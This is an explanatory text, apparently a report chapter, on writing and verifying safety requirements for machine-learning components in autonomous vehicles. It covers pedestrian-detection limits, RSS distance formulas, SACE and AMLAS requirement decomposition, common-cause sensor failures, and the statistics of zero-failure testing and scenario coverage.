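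Traceability means that an engineer can follow a requirement back to the need behind it, and forward to the part of the design that implements it and the tests that check it. In ordinary software, a requirement may trace forward to particular lines of code. In a neural network, it may trace only to the whole network or a broad set of training data. The developer can then show that the network handles particular examples, but not that it handles every case the requirement covers. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest compensating with more tests, or with requirements that specify more clearly what the network can and cannot detect.

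A requirement is verifiable only if some method can establish whether the system meets it. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, estimated how many of the methods in ISO 26262, the main standard on malfunctions in road vehicles, still apply to machine learning, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. If engineers have a specification but cannot interpret the trained model, they can still use 97% of the testing methods but only 26% of the other verification methods, such as inspecting the code. Without a specification, they lose about half of both kinds, even if they can interpret the model. A written requirement therefore matters more for a learned component than for ordinary code, because engineers must rely mostly on testing to verify it.

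The last of the five is feasibility. A developer may not know until after training whether the detector can reach 1 in 10,000. If it reaches only 1 in 2,000, the developer can improve it, restrict where and how fast the vehicle drives, or relax the threshold. Relaxing the threshold is easiest, but the developer must then argue again that the vehicle would be safe enough.

### Other forms of requirement

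The pedestrian requirement describes a scenario. Developers and regulators can express the same concern in other forms.

| Form | Example | What testers can check | What it leaves vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative risk target | At most one collision with a pedestrian per 10 million km | The fleet's record, given enough distance | What the vehicle should do in a particular encounter |
| Scenario requirement | The 40 km/h requirement above | Behaviour in that scenario | Scenarios that nobody wrote down |
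| Formal driving rule | Keep at least the distance that a formula gives | Every moment of a recorded drive | Whether the values in the formula are right |
| Comparison with a careful driver | Avoid any collision that an attentive driver would avoid | The vehicle and a model of the driver, in the same scenario | How quickly an attentive driver reacts |
| Training-data requirement | Include at least 5,000 night-time images of people in wheelchairs | The contents of the data set | What the component learned from it |

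A developer can use a risk target to set the threshold in a scenario requirement, but only by assuming how often the scenario occurs. If a vehicle hits someone in 1 of every 10,000 encounters and has one encounter every 1,000 km, it will hit someone every 10 million km on average. In a crowded city centre with an encounter every 10 km, the same vehicle would hit someone every 100,000 km.

The requirement to be "as good as a careful driver" also depends on numbers, and it can be checked only once somebody has chosen the driver's reaction time. At 40 km/h, with braking at 6 m/s², a driver who reacts in one second stops in about 21 metres and avoids the pedestrian 28 metres ahead. A driver who takes two seconds needs about 33 metres and hits the pedestrian.

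Requirements on training data are specific to machine learning. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) observe in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that machine learning developers typically replace detailed software specifications with representative data sets. Their method for building a safety case therefore has one stage for requirements on the learned component and another for the data. The usual criteria for data are relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. A data set can be complete only relative to a list of what it should contain. Shahbeigi and Hawkins found only one framework that supplies such a list. It collects the relevant concepts in a domain and their variations, then compares them with what is in the data.

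### Driving rules as formulas

The best-known formal driving rules are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed in 2017. One of its rules gives the minimum safe distance behind another car:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2c

Here v is the speed of the car behind, u is the speed of the car in front, and ρ is the response time of the car behind. The formula assumes the worst case within stated limits, in which the car behind accelerates at a until it responds, then brakes at only b, while the car in front brakes as hard as c. The terms add up the distance the car behind needs to stop and subtract the distance the car in front covers while stopping.

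If both cars are travelling at 40 km/h, with a response time of half a second, a of 2 m/s², b of 4 m/s² and c of 8 m/s², the minimum distance is 16.4 metres. Anyone with an accurate log of the drive can check whether the rear car kept this distance, without waiting for a crash. But if the car in front can actually brake at 10 m/s², the safe distance is 18 metres, and a car that kept 16.4 metres away may still hit it. The values are domain assumptions, and the formula cannot show whether they are true. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard, lists the kinds of assumption about other road users that such models should cover, but leaves the values to whoever applies it.

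Rules can also conflict, as when a car has to cross a solid line to give a pedestrian enough room. In 2019, engineers at nuTonomy, a driverless-car company, proposed ordered "rulebooks" for such conflicts. A rulebook measures how badly a possible path breaks each rule and ranks some rules above others, so that crossing the line to keep clear of the pedestrian is better than staying behind it and passing too close. A tester can check whether the car chose the better path under the ranking, but somebody has to defend the ranking separately because it is a value judgement.

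Traffic law is often too vague to translate in full. In *RBT4DNN*, Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025) turned part of a Virginia law against following too closely into a rule that if another vehicle is in the same lane and within 10 metres in front, the learned component shall not accelerate. This "if, then, shall" form separates the triggering condition from the required behaviour. They deliberately made the rule weaker than the law, which they interpret as requiring a gap of at least two seconds. A car following at a steady 11 metres on a motorway would obey the rule and still break the law, but any violation of the rule is supposed to be a violation of the law.

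The rule works only above 18 km/h, the speed at which a car covers 10 metres in two seconds. In a traffic jam, a car 9 metres behind another can reasonably accelerate from a standstill, but the rule forbids it. The rule needs a minimum speed in its triggering condition, or an operating domain that excludes slow traffic. Because the rule is explicit, a reader can find this problem with simple arithmetic.

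### Partial specification

A more basic objection to asking for a specification is that developers use machine learning precisely for tasks that nobody can fully specify. If engineers could say exactly which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, they would not need to train a detector.

The objection is much weaker for the vehicle as a whole. A tester who puts a dummy in the road knows it is there and can see whether the car hits it. The 40 km/h requirement needs reasonable agreement about who counts as a pedestrian, but not a description of how pedestrians look to a camera.

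The objection is partly right for the detector itself. Salay and Czarnecki accept that nobody can completely specify "pedestrian", but they do not accept the training set as a substitute, because it is finite and may contain too few of the rare cases that matter most for safety. They recommend writing the strongest partial specification available and adding requirements on the data. A partial specification is a constraint that every input and output must satisfy, but it does not determine the right output for every input.

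Salay and Czarnecki give two example conditions for a pedestrian detector. Anything standing up with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected, is very likely a pedestrian, so the detector should classify it as one. Anything 8 feet tall or more is very likely not a pedestrian, so the detector should reject it. Neither condition covers someone in a wheelchair, which the detector has to learn from examples. The conditions aren't perfect even where they apply, since a shop mannequin has two arms and two legs. Salay and Czarnecki also point out that the first condition defines a pedestrian, which nobody can fully specify, in terms of things like legs and torsos, which nobody can fully specify either.

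Sometimes a stricter requirement is easier to specify. "Detect all obstacles within 10 metres" covers pedestrians without requiring the vehicle to recognise them, and engineers can meet it with radar, lidar and conventional programming. This is enough if the vehicle only needs to avoid whatever is in front of it, but not if a collision is unavoidable and the vehicle must identify which of two obstacles is a person.

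Another kind of partial specification is an invariant, which requires the output to stay the same when the input changes in a certain way. If a detector finds a pedestrian in an image, it should still find one after testers shift the image by a pixel or add snow. They can check this without knowing whether the original answer was right. But enough snow would hide the pedestrian from anybody, so the requirement has to specify how much snow the detector must tolerate.

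### Using people to set the limit

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) uses experiments to set the limit on the image changes a system must tolerate. Its principle is that if a change to an image does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the machine's either.

The measure of image change had to work for frost, blur and brightness alike. Image-editing settings are unsuitable because the same increase in brightness can improve a dark picture and ruin a bright one. The score used instead was 1 minus an established estimate of how much of an image's visual information survives. A score of 0 means no visible harm, and 1 means nothing recognisable is left.

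About 2,000 people took part online. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and participants had to say whether it showed a car. For each of eight kinds of change, Hu and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of original and altered images and collected five answers per image. They looked for the score at which people's performance dropped by a statistically significant amount. For frost, accuracy held up to a score of 0.84, and people kept giving the same answer as for the original image up to 0.91.

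Each limit produces a requirement. Up to 0.84, the machine's accuracy on frosted images must be at least as high as on the originals. Up to 0.91, its answers must match those it gave on the originals about as often as they do when the images have barely changed. The second requirement is useful for unlabelled images because it does not depend on the correct answer.

Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements at 95% confidence. Some of the shortfalls were small. Frost reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used network, from 99.6% to 99.1%, and that of a standard classifier for small, low-resolution images from 99.6% to 95.7%. The test is also severe. A classifier has to show with 95% confidence that it loses no accuracy, so one that was exactly as accurate on frosted images as on unfrosted ones would usually fail. The classifiers date from 2022 or earlier,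 so the results are weak evidence of how current ones would do.

The requirements are relative, which is a serious limitation if a developer uses them alone. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier passes by getting a third of the original images right and a third of the brightened ones. A developer would need to add a requirement on accuracy in clear conditions. The limits also apply only to images similar to those in the experiment. For frost on low-resolution images, the limit was 0.61 instead of 0.84. The limits depend somewhat on the number of participants too. With fewer participants, it takes a larger change to the images before the drop in human performance is statistically significant, so the machine must tolerate a wider range of changes.

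Recognising a car in a photograph is also very different from noticing a pedestrian while driving. The participants saw a single still image for a fifth of a second, whereas a driver can look again and see movement. A machine that matched the participants might still do worse than a careful driver.

A larger follow-up by Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, used 7,718 participants, 14 kinds of image corruption and 16 categories of object. It compared people and machines over the whole range from a perfect image to an unrecognisable one, rather than looking for a single cut-off. One of its measures is 1 minus the machine's total shortfall, expressed as a fraction of total human performance. A score of 1 means the machine was at least as good as an average person at every level of corruption.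 No model matched people across the whole range, though a few did slightly better at some levels.

A developer could turn this measure into a requirement by setting a minimum score. But a score below 1 may come from a small shortfall everywhere or a large one in heavy frost, and the second could be much more dangerous. The measure also weights every level of corruption equally by default. Shen and colleagues suggest changing the weights to suit the application, for example by giving heavy snow more weight for a system in the Arctic.

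A developer also has to decide which conditions to consider. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025), a position paper from the University of York, proposes that domain, sensor and safety experts identify what can degrade a camera's images in the operating domain. They then examine how well the requirements cover the situations in which this could happen. This is meant to avoid writing a separate requirement for every kind of degradation, which would be unmanageable and would still leave gaps.

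## Carrying a requirement down to sensors and learned components

The pedestrian requirement limits collisions to 1 in 10,000 encounters for the vehicle as a whole, so no single team can meet it alone. One team trains the detector, another writes the planning software, and the brakes probably come from a supplier. Each team needs its own requirement, and someone has to show that if every part meets its requirement, the vehicle will meet the original one.

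This is Zave and Jackson's formula one level down. R is now the vehicle's requirement, S is the set of requirements on the parts, and W includes how the parts fit together and facts about roads and people. The deduction can fail even when every part works as specified, so engineers need a new argument each time they divide a requirement.

### The safe operating concept and the tiers below it

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, University of York, 2026) describes a method for carrying requirements down to sensors and learned components. The method starts from a "safe operating concept", which contains a definition of "sufficiently safe" and a set of safety requirements on the system's behaviour. The concept may also include reduced operating domains, narrower conditions that apply when something has gone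 wrong. For example, a shuttle whose long-range sensors have failed may still carry its passengers to a safe place, but only at low speed.

Requirements at this level describe behaviour visible from outside the vehicle. For example, a car shall keep enough distance from the vehicle in front to react if that vehicle suddenly brakes. Hawkins and colleagues warn against writing this as a requirement on the braking system. Late detection can also lead to a rear-end collision, and a requirement on the brakes would not cover it.

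Engineers then work down through tiers of design. Tier 0 is the whole vehicle. In the SACE example, the next tier consists of sensing, control and actuation. Sensing divides into devices such as cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and control divides into perception, planning and decision. Perception divides again into localisation, detection and prediction. At each tier, the engineers write requirements for the parts, propose a design and look for new ways it could fail. They often have to go back and revise earlier work. For example, if a bought-in sensor cannot meet its requirement, they may have to add another component and divide the requirements again.

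At every tier, somebody also has to check that the new requirements keep the intent of the ones above. Hawkins and colleagues describe this as checking that each higher requirement "can be satisfied" if engineers correctly implement the lower ones. A reviewer should want a slightly stronger claim, that it *will* be satisfied. The developer also has to explain why the lower requirements are sufficient, because linking them to the higher one in a database doesn't show that they are.

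Hawkins and colleagues admit that some of the information needed to judge the lower requirements "will always remain implicit", although the top-level requirement could in theory contain all of it. The environment is too complex to describe in full, and later design decisions call for details that nobody could have known at the start. For example, nobody can say how quickly a lens must clear itself of rain until the designers have chosen a camera. A reviewer who only compares the wording of two tiers may therefore miss something that the writers of the upper tier took for granted.

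### Dividing up 1 in 10,000

The developer can divide the limit of 1 in 10,000, or 10 in 100,000, among perception, planning and braking. The three also have to share the time available. The vehicle can take up to about 1.6 seconds to start braking and still stop for a pedestrian who enters the road 2.5 seconds ahead, as calculated in the last section. The figures below are illustrative.

| Part | What counts as a failure | Limit per 100,000 encounters | Time allowed |
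|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | It does not report the pedestrian in time | 5 | 0.8 seconds |
| Planning | It would not answer a report with a command to brake in time | 3 | 0.3 seconds |
| Braking | It would not answer a command by slowing the car at 6 m/s² in time | 2 | 0.4 seconds |
| Total | | 10 | 1.5 seconds |

Suppose that contact happens only when at least one part fails. Adding up the encounters in which each part fails then counts every contact at least once, so there can be at most 10 contacts in 100,000 encounters. An encounter in which two parts fail, perhaps because they share a power supply, counts twice, which can only make the sum too high. In symbols:

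P(A or B or C) ≤ P(A) + P(B) + P(C)

This holds whether or not the failures are independent. If each part is tested at 95% confidence, the claim about the whole vehicle also holds at 95% confidence. A vehicle that is worse than 1 in 10,000 must have at least one part that is worse than its own limit, and that part has at most a 5% chance of passing its test.

The weak point is the assumption that contact happens only when a part fails. Perception might report a pedestrian in time but place her on the pavement, 1.5 metres to the left of her true position in the road. The planner would not brake for someone on the pavement, so the car would hit her. Every part would have met its limit in the table, because the perception requirement covers when to report a pedestrian but not where. The developer has to add a requirement on position and then look for other omissions. The sum is reliable only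 if the list of failures is complete, and testing the parts separately cannot show that it is.

### Where multiplication misleads

A single sensor is unlikely to miss as few as 5 pedestrians in 100,000, so designers use several. Suppose that a camera and a lidar each miss 1 pedestrian in 100, and that the car brakes if either one reports a pedestrian. If the misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian in 1 encounter in 10,000 (1/100 × 1/100). That is still twice the rate the table allows for perception, but a third sensor of the same quality would apparently reduce it to 1 in a million.

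Suppose that a tenth of each sensor's misses have a shared cause, such as thick spray from a lorry. In a million encounters, each sensor misses 10,000 pedestrians. Spray hides 1,000 of them from both sensors. Each sensor has 9,000 other misses, and about 81 of these coincide by chance (9,000 × 9,000 / 1,000,000). Both sensors miss about 1,081 pedestrians in total, or roughly 1 in 900. This is more than ten times the number given by multiplying their miss rates, and more than twenty times perception's allowance. Adding a third sensor that spray also blinds would remove nearly all of the 81 chance misses but none of the 1,000 caused by spray.

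A developer who multiplies failure rates is therefore assuming that the failures are independent, and this domain assumption needs its own evidence. Hawkins and colleagues note that redundancy works only with diversity, since identical components fail in the same way when they receive the same inputs. They suggest having different teams develop the redundant components, or even writing different specifications for them, but warn that diversity is particularly hard to achieve in software. Machine learning adds new ways to lose diversity, since two networks with quite different designs may make the same mistake if their developers trained them on the same badly labelled images.

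It is sometimes reasonable to assume that two systems fail independently. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, give the example of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with a computerised reactor protection system and a hard-wired backup. The backup has no program, so it cannot have a programming error. Because the two systems had sufficiently independent failure modes, the project could split the risk between them and accept less evidence for the software. The case for independence is weaker for a camera and a lidar on the same roof, since both must detect the same person through the same weather.

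Extra sensors also affect false alarms. If each sensor raises a false alarm in 1 encounter in 1,000 and either can trigger braking, there may be up to 2 false alarms in 1,000 encounters. Requiring both to agree would reduce false alarms but could raise misses to 2 in 100. A perception requirement that limits only misses is inadequate, because a car could satisfy it by braking for everything.

### From metres to pixels

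A requirement on perception still refers to people and metres, but a learned model takes in pixels and outputs bounding boxes and scores. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), the companion method to SACE, covers how to translate the requirement into the model's terms. Paterson and colleagues describe AMLAS with a worked example of a car that must detect stop signs.

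They begin with how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver, and how many signs the car will pass in that distance. They also consider how many video frames of each sign the detector will receive, how many detections the decision software needs, and how far away the car must be to stop comfortably. This leads to three requirements on the component:

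- It detects any stop sign on the vehicle's planned path in 95% of the frames in which there is one within 80 metres.
- The probability that it reports a sign that does not exist is below 1% in each frame.
- It places signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

These requirements would also apply to a component that used no machine learning. The next step is to write requirements for the model itself, and AMLAS calls for at least two kinds, performance and robustness. The performance requirement in the example is a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This is a standard score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a detector finds more of the objects present, reports fewer that are not there, and draws boxes that overlap the true ones. The robustness requirement is to maintain that score across listed ranges of rain, fog, glare and ambient light, and for signs that are partly hidden or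 damaged.

Paterson and colleagues expect the developer to justify this translation, through expert review or by simulating a system that obeys the model's requirements. In their own example, a detector that found the sign in exactly 90% of frames, with perfect boxes and no false alarms, would have an average precision of about 0.90. It would meet the model's requirement but fall short of the 95% required of the component. This supports their point that a single threshold is rarely enough for safety.

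Position is harder still, because the score depends on how well two boxes overlap in the image, and a sign 81.2 metres away looks almost exactly like one 80 metres away. If the boxes differed only by that change in size, they would overlap by 97%, so a good overlap is weak evidence about distance. Paterson and colleagues propose to show that any overlap poor enough to fail the score implies a position error above the 1.2-metre limit. But the argument needs the converse, that any position error above the limit produces a failing score.

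The 95% is also ambiguous, because it could apply to each sign separately or to all the signs together. A car travelling at 50 km/h takes nearly 6 seconds to cover 80 metres, during which a camera running at 30 frames a second records about 170 frames. Missing nine of them at random would do no harm. But a detector that detects 19 signs in every frame and never detects the twentieth, because someone has painted over it, also succeeds in 95% of frames if the tester counts all the signs together. Extra frames do not help in that case, because the paint causes every miss. The requirement should state that the 95% applies to each sign separately.

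These are faults in a teaching example, and a developer following AMLAS properly would have a good chance of catching them in review. But little published guidance covers this step. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) discusses two earlier examples that include reasons for the choice of measures and values, but finds little in them about how to derive the values from safety objectives. Shahbeigi and Hawkins observe that neither SACE nor AMLAS gives detailed guidance on how to write requirements for learned components or how to assess them. Hawkins helped to write both, so this is partly self-criticism. Version 1.1 of SACE came out after this criticism, but mainly changed the verification stage.

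### The semantic gap

The semantic gap is the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification requires. Hawkins and colleagues write that this gap can be large in autonomous systems, which makes it harder to preserve the intent of a requirement as engineers break the requirement down. Conventional systems often rely on a human operator to make up the difference. For example, a driver knows without being told that a child may be running after a ball that rolls into the road.

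The intention behind the pedestrian requirement is presumably that the car should slow down for the ball, but the requirement applies only once a pedestrian enters the road. One tier down, perception has to report pedestrians within 0.8 seconds. Below that, the model's requirement may be a score for objects labelled "pedestrian". An engineer who sees only the model's requirement could reasonably train the detector to ignore balls, and it would still pass every test.

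Hawkins and colleagues recommend project dictionaries and formal definitions of the concepts in the operating domain, so that everyone uses a word in the same sense. These help when two teams mean different things by "pedestrian", but they don't help when everyone has overlooked something, such as the ball.

Simulation may reveal some of the omissions, but it can reveal the problem with the ball only if the simulated scene includes a ball. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) uses a deliberately small example, with a learned pedestrian detector and a conventional brake controller, to evaluate a method for writing requirements for systems with learned components. The method separates the safety requirements, the assumptions about the environment and the components. If a simulated car hits someone, an engineer can ask whether a component broke its requirement, an assumption was false or the requirements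 left something out.

### The "4+1" principles

Hawkins, Habli and Kelly derived five safety principles for software in general from existing standards and good practice. The fifth applies across the other four. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) argue in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* that gaps in assurance must be closed before AI-based autonomous systems can match the integrity of conventional safety-critical ones, and they look for the causes of those gaps in the uncertainties of the safety argument. The right-hand column below applies the difficulties described so far to each principle.

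| Principle | What it requires | What is harder with a learned component |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety requirements address the ways in which the software can contribute to hazards | A city street presents too many scenarios to specify in full |
| 2 | The requirements keep their intent as engineers divide them up | "Pedestrian" becomes a set of labels, and metres become overlapping boxes |
| 3 | The software satisfies the requirements | Engineers cannot check a neural network by reading it, so they rely mostly on tests |
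| 4 | The developer identifies and mitigates hazardous behaviour that the software might show | Some of the behaviour comes from training, not from a design that anyone can analyse |
| 4+1 | Confidence in the other four is in proportion to the software's contribution to risk | Perception may contribute most of the risk and have the least certain evidence |

Principle 3 is about satisfaction, while Principles 1, 2 and 4 are mostly about adequacy. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly found that guidance on Principle 3 formed the core of the standards they examined. The standards also required engineers to trace each requirement to the one above it, but were weaker on recording why the lower requirement was sufficient.

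Their example for Principle 2 is the Warsaw landing. The first section explained the accident by a false domain assumption, while they explain it by detailed requirements that lost the intent of a valid high-level requirement. The two accounts are compatible, because the detailed requirements would have kept that intent if the assumption had been true.

Principle 4 covers hazards that the design itself introduces. In 2005, a Boeing 777 flying from Perth to Kuala Lumpur gave its crew false indications and its autopilot behaved dangerously, though the crew returned safely to Perth. One of the aircraft's accelerometers had failed about four years earlier, and the software had correctly switched to a backup. But after a restart, the software no longer treated the first accelerometer as faulty, so when the backup failed too, the software went back to the broken one. To find this fault, someone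 had to ask what this particular design would do after a restart, because dividing up a requirement for accurate readings would not have revealed it. The equivalent question for a trained network is much less clear.

### Causal models

Burton and colleagues identify extensions to conventional assurance that, in combination, "may go some way" to reducing the gaps. One line of work from the same group uses causal models, which represent what affects what. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos, Shahbeigi Roudposhti and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version for safety that combines causes, probabilities and explicit constraints to describe the conditions in which a system can operate safely. The paper aims to close the semantic gap by using this model to trace hazards to their causes and pass requirements down from one level to the next.

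Many AI systems already contain a model that predicts what will happen around them. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) explains why prediction is not enough. A model may learn that poor visibility is associated with collisions, but a safety engineer needs to know how safety would change if visibility worsened.

Suppose a fleet's records show no more collisions in fog than in clear weather, because its cars slow to 25 km/h in fog. A model that had learned only this pattern might treat fog as harmless. A causal model would have arrows from fog to the car's speed and to the distance at which it detects people, and from each of those to collisions. An engineer could use this model to predict what would happen if the cars drove through fog at 40 km/h. If they detect people at 14 metres but need about 16 metres to stop, they would hit people.

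Engineers can also use the causal model to help decide where to put the requirement. Either the detector must detect people at least 16 metres away in fog, or the planner must keep the car below about 37 km/h. Each option leaves a record of why the requirement exists, which Hawkins, Habli and Kelly found weak in the standards. If the model has arrows from spray to both the camera and the lidar, their misses are not independent, so multiplying their failure rates does not give the probability that both miss.

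So far, researchers have mostly tried such models on worked examples. Zou and colleagues illustrate theirs by analysing hazards and deriving requirements in automated driving. An earlier study, *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022), works through reduced road friction in detail and uses a small example to evaluate its measures of a causal model's quality. In *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications* (2025), Heyn, Mao and colleagues use causal models to derive requirements on both a learned model and its data. They demonstrate the method on one industrial fault detection system and call the work a vision paper.

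These examples make the idea plausible, but they fall far short of a safety case for a complete vehicle. A more persuasive trial would have two teams analyse the same system, one with causal models and one with ordinary hazard analysis, and compare the requirements each team missed. The models also depend on what their makers know. If nobody realises that spray affects the lidar, the model will lack that arrow and support the same mistaken multiplication as before.

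## Showing that a stated requirement is met

Once perception, planning and braking each have a limit, the developer has to show that every part meets its limit and that the assembled vehicle has at most 1 contact in 10,000 encounters. This takes several kinds of evidence, because a proof can cover every case only in a model, and road driving tests the real car only in the situations that arise.

### What each kind of evidence can confirm

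| Evidence | Requirement it suits | Example | What the developer must also justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis and proof | A rule that must hold in every case | The planner always commands braking when perception reports a pedestrian in the car's path | The model matches the real software and road |
| Component tests | A limit on one part | Perception misses at most 5 pedestrians in 100,000 | The test inputs resemble those on the road |
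| Simulation | Behaviour in many versions of a scenario, including dangerous ones | The car avoids a child who runs out from behind a van | Simulated sensors, people and brakes behave like real ones |
| Track tests | Physical performance in a scenario that testers can stage | The car stops from 40 km/h within 16 metres | The dummies and the track resemble people and streets |
| Supervised road driving | The rate of a frequent event in real traffic | The car brakes for nothing at most once in 1,000 km | What would have happened if the operator had not taken over |
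| Field data | The rate of crashes across a fleet | The fleet has fewer injury crashes than human drivers | The comparison is fair, and the results still apply to the current software |

Hawkins and colleagues see coverage as the main advantage of formal proof, since a proof establishes a property for the whole model. But the formal property may not capture what the requirement meant, and the model may omit something important about the software or the road. They recommend using proof with caution and combining it with testing. In the pedestrian example, a proof about the planner could replace many planning tests, but it would not help much with perception, because nobody can completely specify "pedestrian".

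When an operator brakes during supervised driving, nobody sees whether the car would have hit the pedestrian. Developers can simulate the rest of the encounter, but the result depends partly on the simulator. Counting how often operators take over is a poor substitute, because the count also depends on how nervous they are. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue against basing safety decisions on the trend in these take-overs, though they consider it useful for planning.

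### The zero-failure test

Suppose a vehicle has probability p of hitting the pedestrian in each encounter. The probability that it avoids contact in one encounter is 1 − p, and the probability that it does so in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim at 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than p, the developer needs enough encounters that a vehicle with rate p would get through them all at most 5% of the time:

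(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3, and for small p the denominator is about −p, so n is about 3/p. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the exact minimum is 29,956 encounters without a contact.

Vehicles that meet the requirement can also fail the test. A vehicle that hits someone in 1 of every 20,000 encounters is twice as safe as required but has only a 22% chance of passing. Even one that is ten times as safe as required will fail about a quarter of the time.

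The developer can allow for bad luck by planning a longer test. If one contact is permitted, the test needs about 47,400 encounters, and a vehicle ten times as good as required passes 92% of the time. But the developer has to choose the longer test in advance. If the developer plans 29,956 encounters, sees one contact and only then extends the test to 47,400, a vehicle right at the limit has two chances to pass. Its total probability of passing is then nearly 8%, so the developer can no longer claim 95% confidence.

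The parts have stricter limits than the whole vehicle, so they need more trials. Perception, planning and braking have limits of 5, 3 and 2 failures in 100,000, so they need about 60,000, 100,000 and 150,000 trials without a failure. These trials may still be cheaper than testing the whole vehicle, since engineers can run perception on recorded drives and test brakes on a rig. The whole vehicle has to encounter real pedestrians or convincing substitutes. If it has one relevant encounter every 1,000 km, 29,956 encounters take about 30 million km of driving. In a crowded city centre with an encounter every 10 km, they take about 300,000 km.

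### Independent, representative and unchanged

At five minutes per run, the developer could finish 29,956 test-track runs in 312 eight-hour days. But if every run used the same dummy in the same dry daylight conditions, the result would be little evidence of how the vehicle performs on streets. The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that they represent the encounters the vehicle will have in service, and that the vehicle stays the same throughout.

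*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) accepts that tests can reasonably be treated as independent for some systems, such as one that rarely has to act and whose state and surroundings reset between demands. A reactor's shutdown system might be one example. A car's successive encounters in the same rainstorm, seen through the same dirty lens, are much less independent. Simulation makes this problem easy to overlook. A developer could produce 30,000 runs by making 100 small changes to each of 300 recorded street scenes. If the car either copes with every version of a scene or fails on all of them, the developer has in effect run only 300 trials, and passing them all supports a limit of only 1 in 100 on the probability of failure.

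Unrepresentative trials can also hide a serious fault. Suppose that people in wheelchairs at dusk account for 1 in 5,000 encounters, and that the car hits all of them. Its collision rate is then twice the limit, but a test set without wheelchairs will never reveal this, however many runs it contains.

### Scenario coverage

Testers therefore need to check coverage, meaning how much of the operating domain the tests reach. Hawkins and colleagues ask whether the test cases cover each safety requirement, a sufficient range of the domain's features and their combinations, the possible operating scenarios, and edge cases (improbable events that could do serious harm).

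Testing every combination of conditions is usually impossible. If the domain has ten features, such as lighting and road surface, and each can take six values, there are about 60 million combinations. There are only 1,620 pairs of values from different features, so testers can aim to include every pair. They may still miss a fault that needs three conditions at once, such as dusk, spray and a wheelchair.

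Good coverage makes the rate harder to calculate, because testers include a larger share of rare cases than the car will meet in service. Suppose half the test encounters are at night, but only a tenth of encounters in service are. The car hits someone in 1 of 2,000 encounters at night and 1 of 100,000 by day. The raw test results give a rate of about 1 in 3,900, which fails the requirement. Weighted by how often each condition occurs in service, the rate is about 1 in 17,000, which meets it. The weights are domain assumptions, and the developer needs evidence for them too.

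One of Waymo's release criteria includes both an assessment of how well the tests cover foreseeable scenarios with high injury potential and a judgement about those nobody has thought of yet. Favarò and colleagues suggest using the rate at which new scenarios turn up as an indicator for that judgement. A falling rate is encouraging if the testers are still looking in new places, but it could also mean they keep looking in the same ones.

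An outside test of an open-source driving system shows why both coverage and rates are worth checking. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe in simulation and on the University of Michigan's test track. The system had 6 of the 14 driving competencies they looked for and crashed about 3 times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. They also found previously unknown unsafe scenarios. A system this bad has only about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 miles without a crash, so refuting a claim of human-level safety takes far less testing than supporting one.

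### When simulation results carry over to the road

Whether a simulator is good enough depends on the requirement. Some simulators give the planner a list of nearby objects without simulating what the sensors detect. These can provide good evidence that the planner brakes in time, but no evidence that the camera would have detected a pedestrian. For the whole-vehicle requirement, the simulated sensor data must include the conditions that cause missed detections in real driving, the simulated people must react plausibly to the car, and the simulated car must steer and brake like the real one.

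The camera and lidar in the last section show what happens when one of these conditions fails. On the road, both sensors miss the same pedestrian in about 1 in 900 encounters, mostly because of spray from lorries. In a simulator without spray, they both miss the pedestrian only by coincidence, and the rate appears to be about 1 in 12,000. Simulating another million encounters would make the developer more confident in that rate but would not correct it, because the simulator would still leave out spray.

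Hawkins and colleagues require the developer to justify the claim that a test environment represents the real operating domain well enough. They suggest connecting real components to the simulation, so that its data are closer to what the system will receive in operation. A developer can also stage some of the simulated scenarios on a track and compare the results. If the real car brakes half a second later than the simulated one, the simulated stopping distances at 40 km/h are more than 5 metres too short. Matching results support the simulator only for conditions similar to those on the track, and the most dangerous scenarios are the hardest to stage.

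The most direct check comes after deployment. Favarò and colleagues describe using simulation, track tests and road tests to estimate how a release will perform, then confirming the estimate with data from the deployed system. These data can show that the simulation was accurate for common events, but confirming its accuracy for rare events may take years.

### What the revised SACE asks for

The July 2026 revision of SACE, the University of York's guidance, sets out the records a developer should keep of this work. There are four:

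- A strategy explains how the different activities, such as testing and proof, combine to give adequate verification.
- A plan lists the test cases and the result required for each, and justifies their coverage and the test environment. For a proof, it justifies the formal properties and the model's assumptions.
- A log records what the testers actually did, when and by whom, what went wrong and how they fixed it.
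- The results compare what happened with the safety requirements and, where necessary, explain why it shows that they were met.

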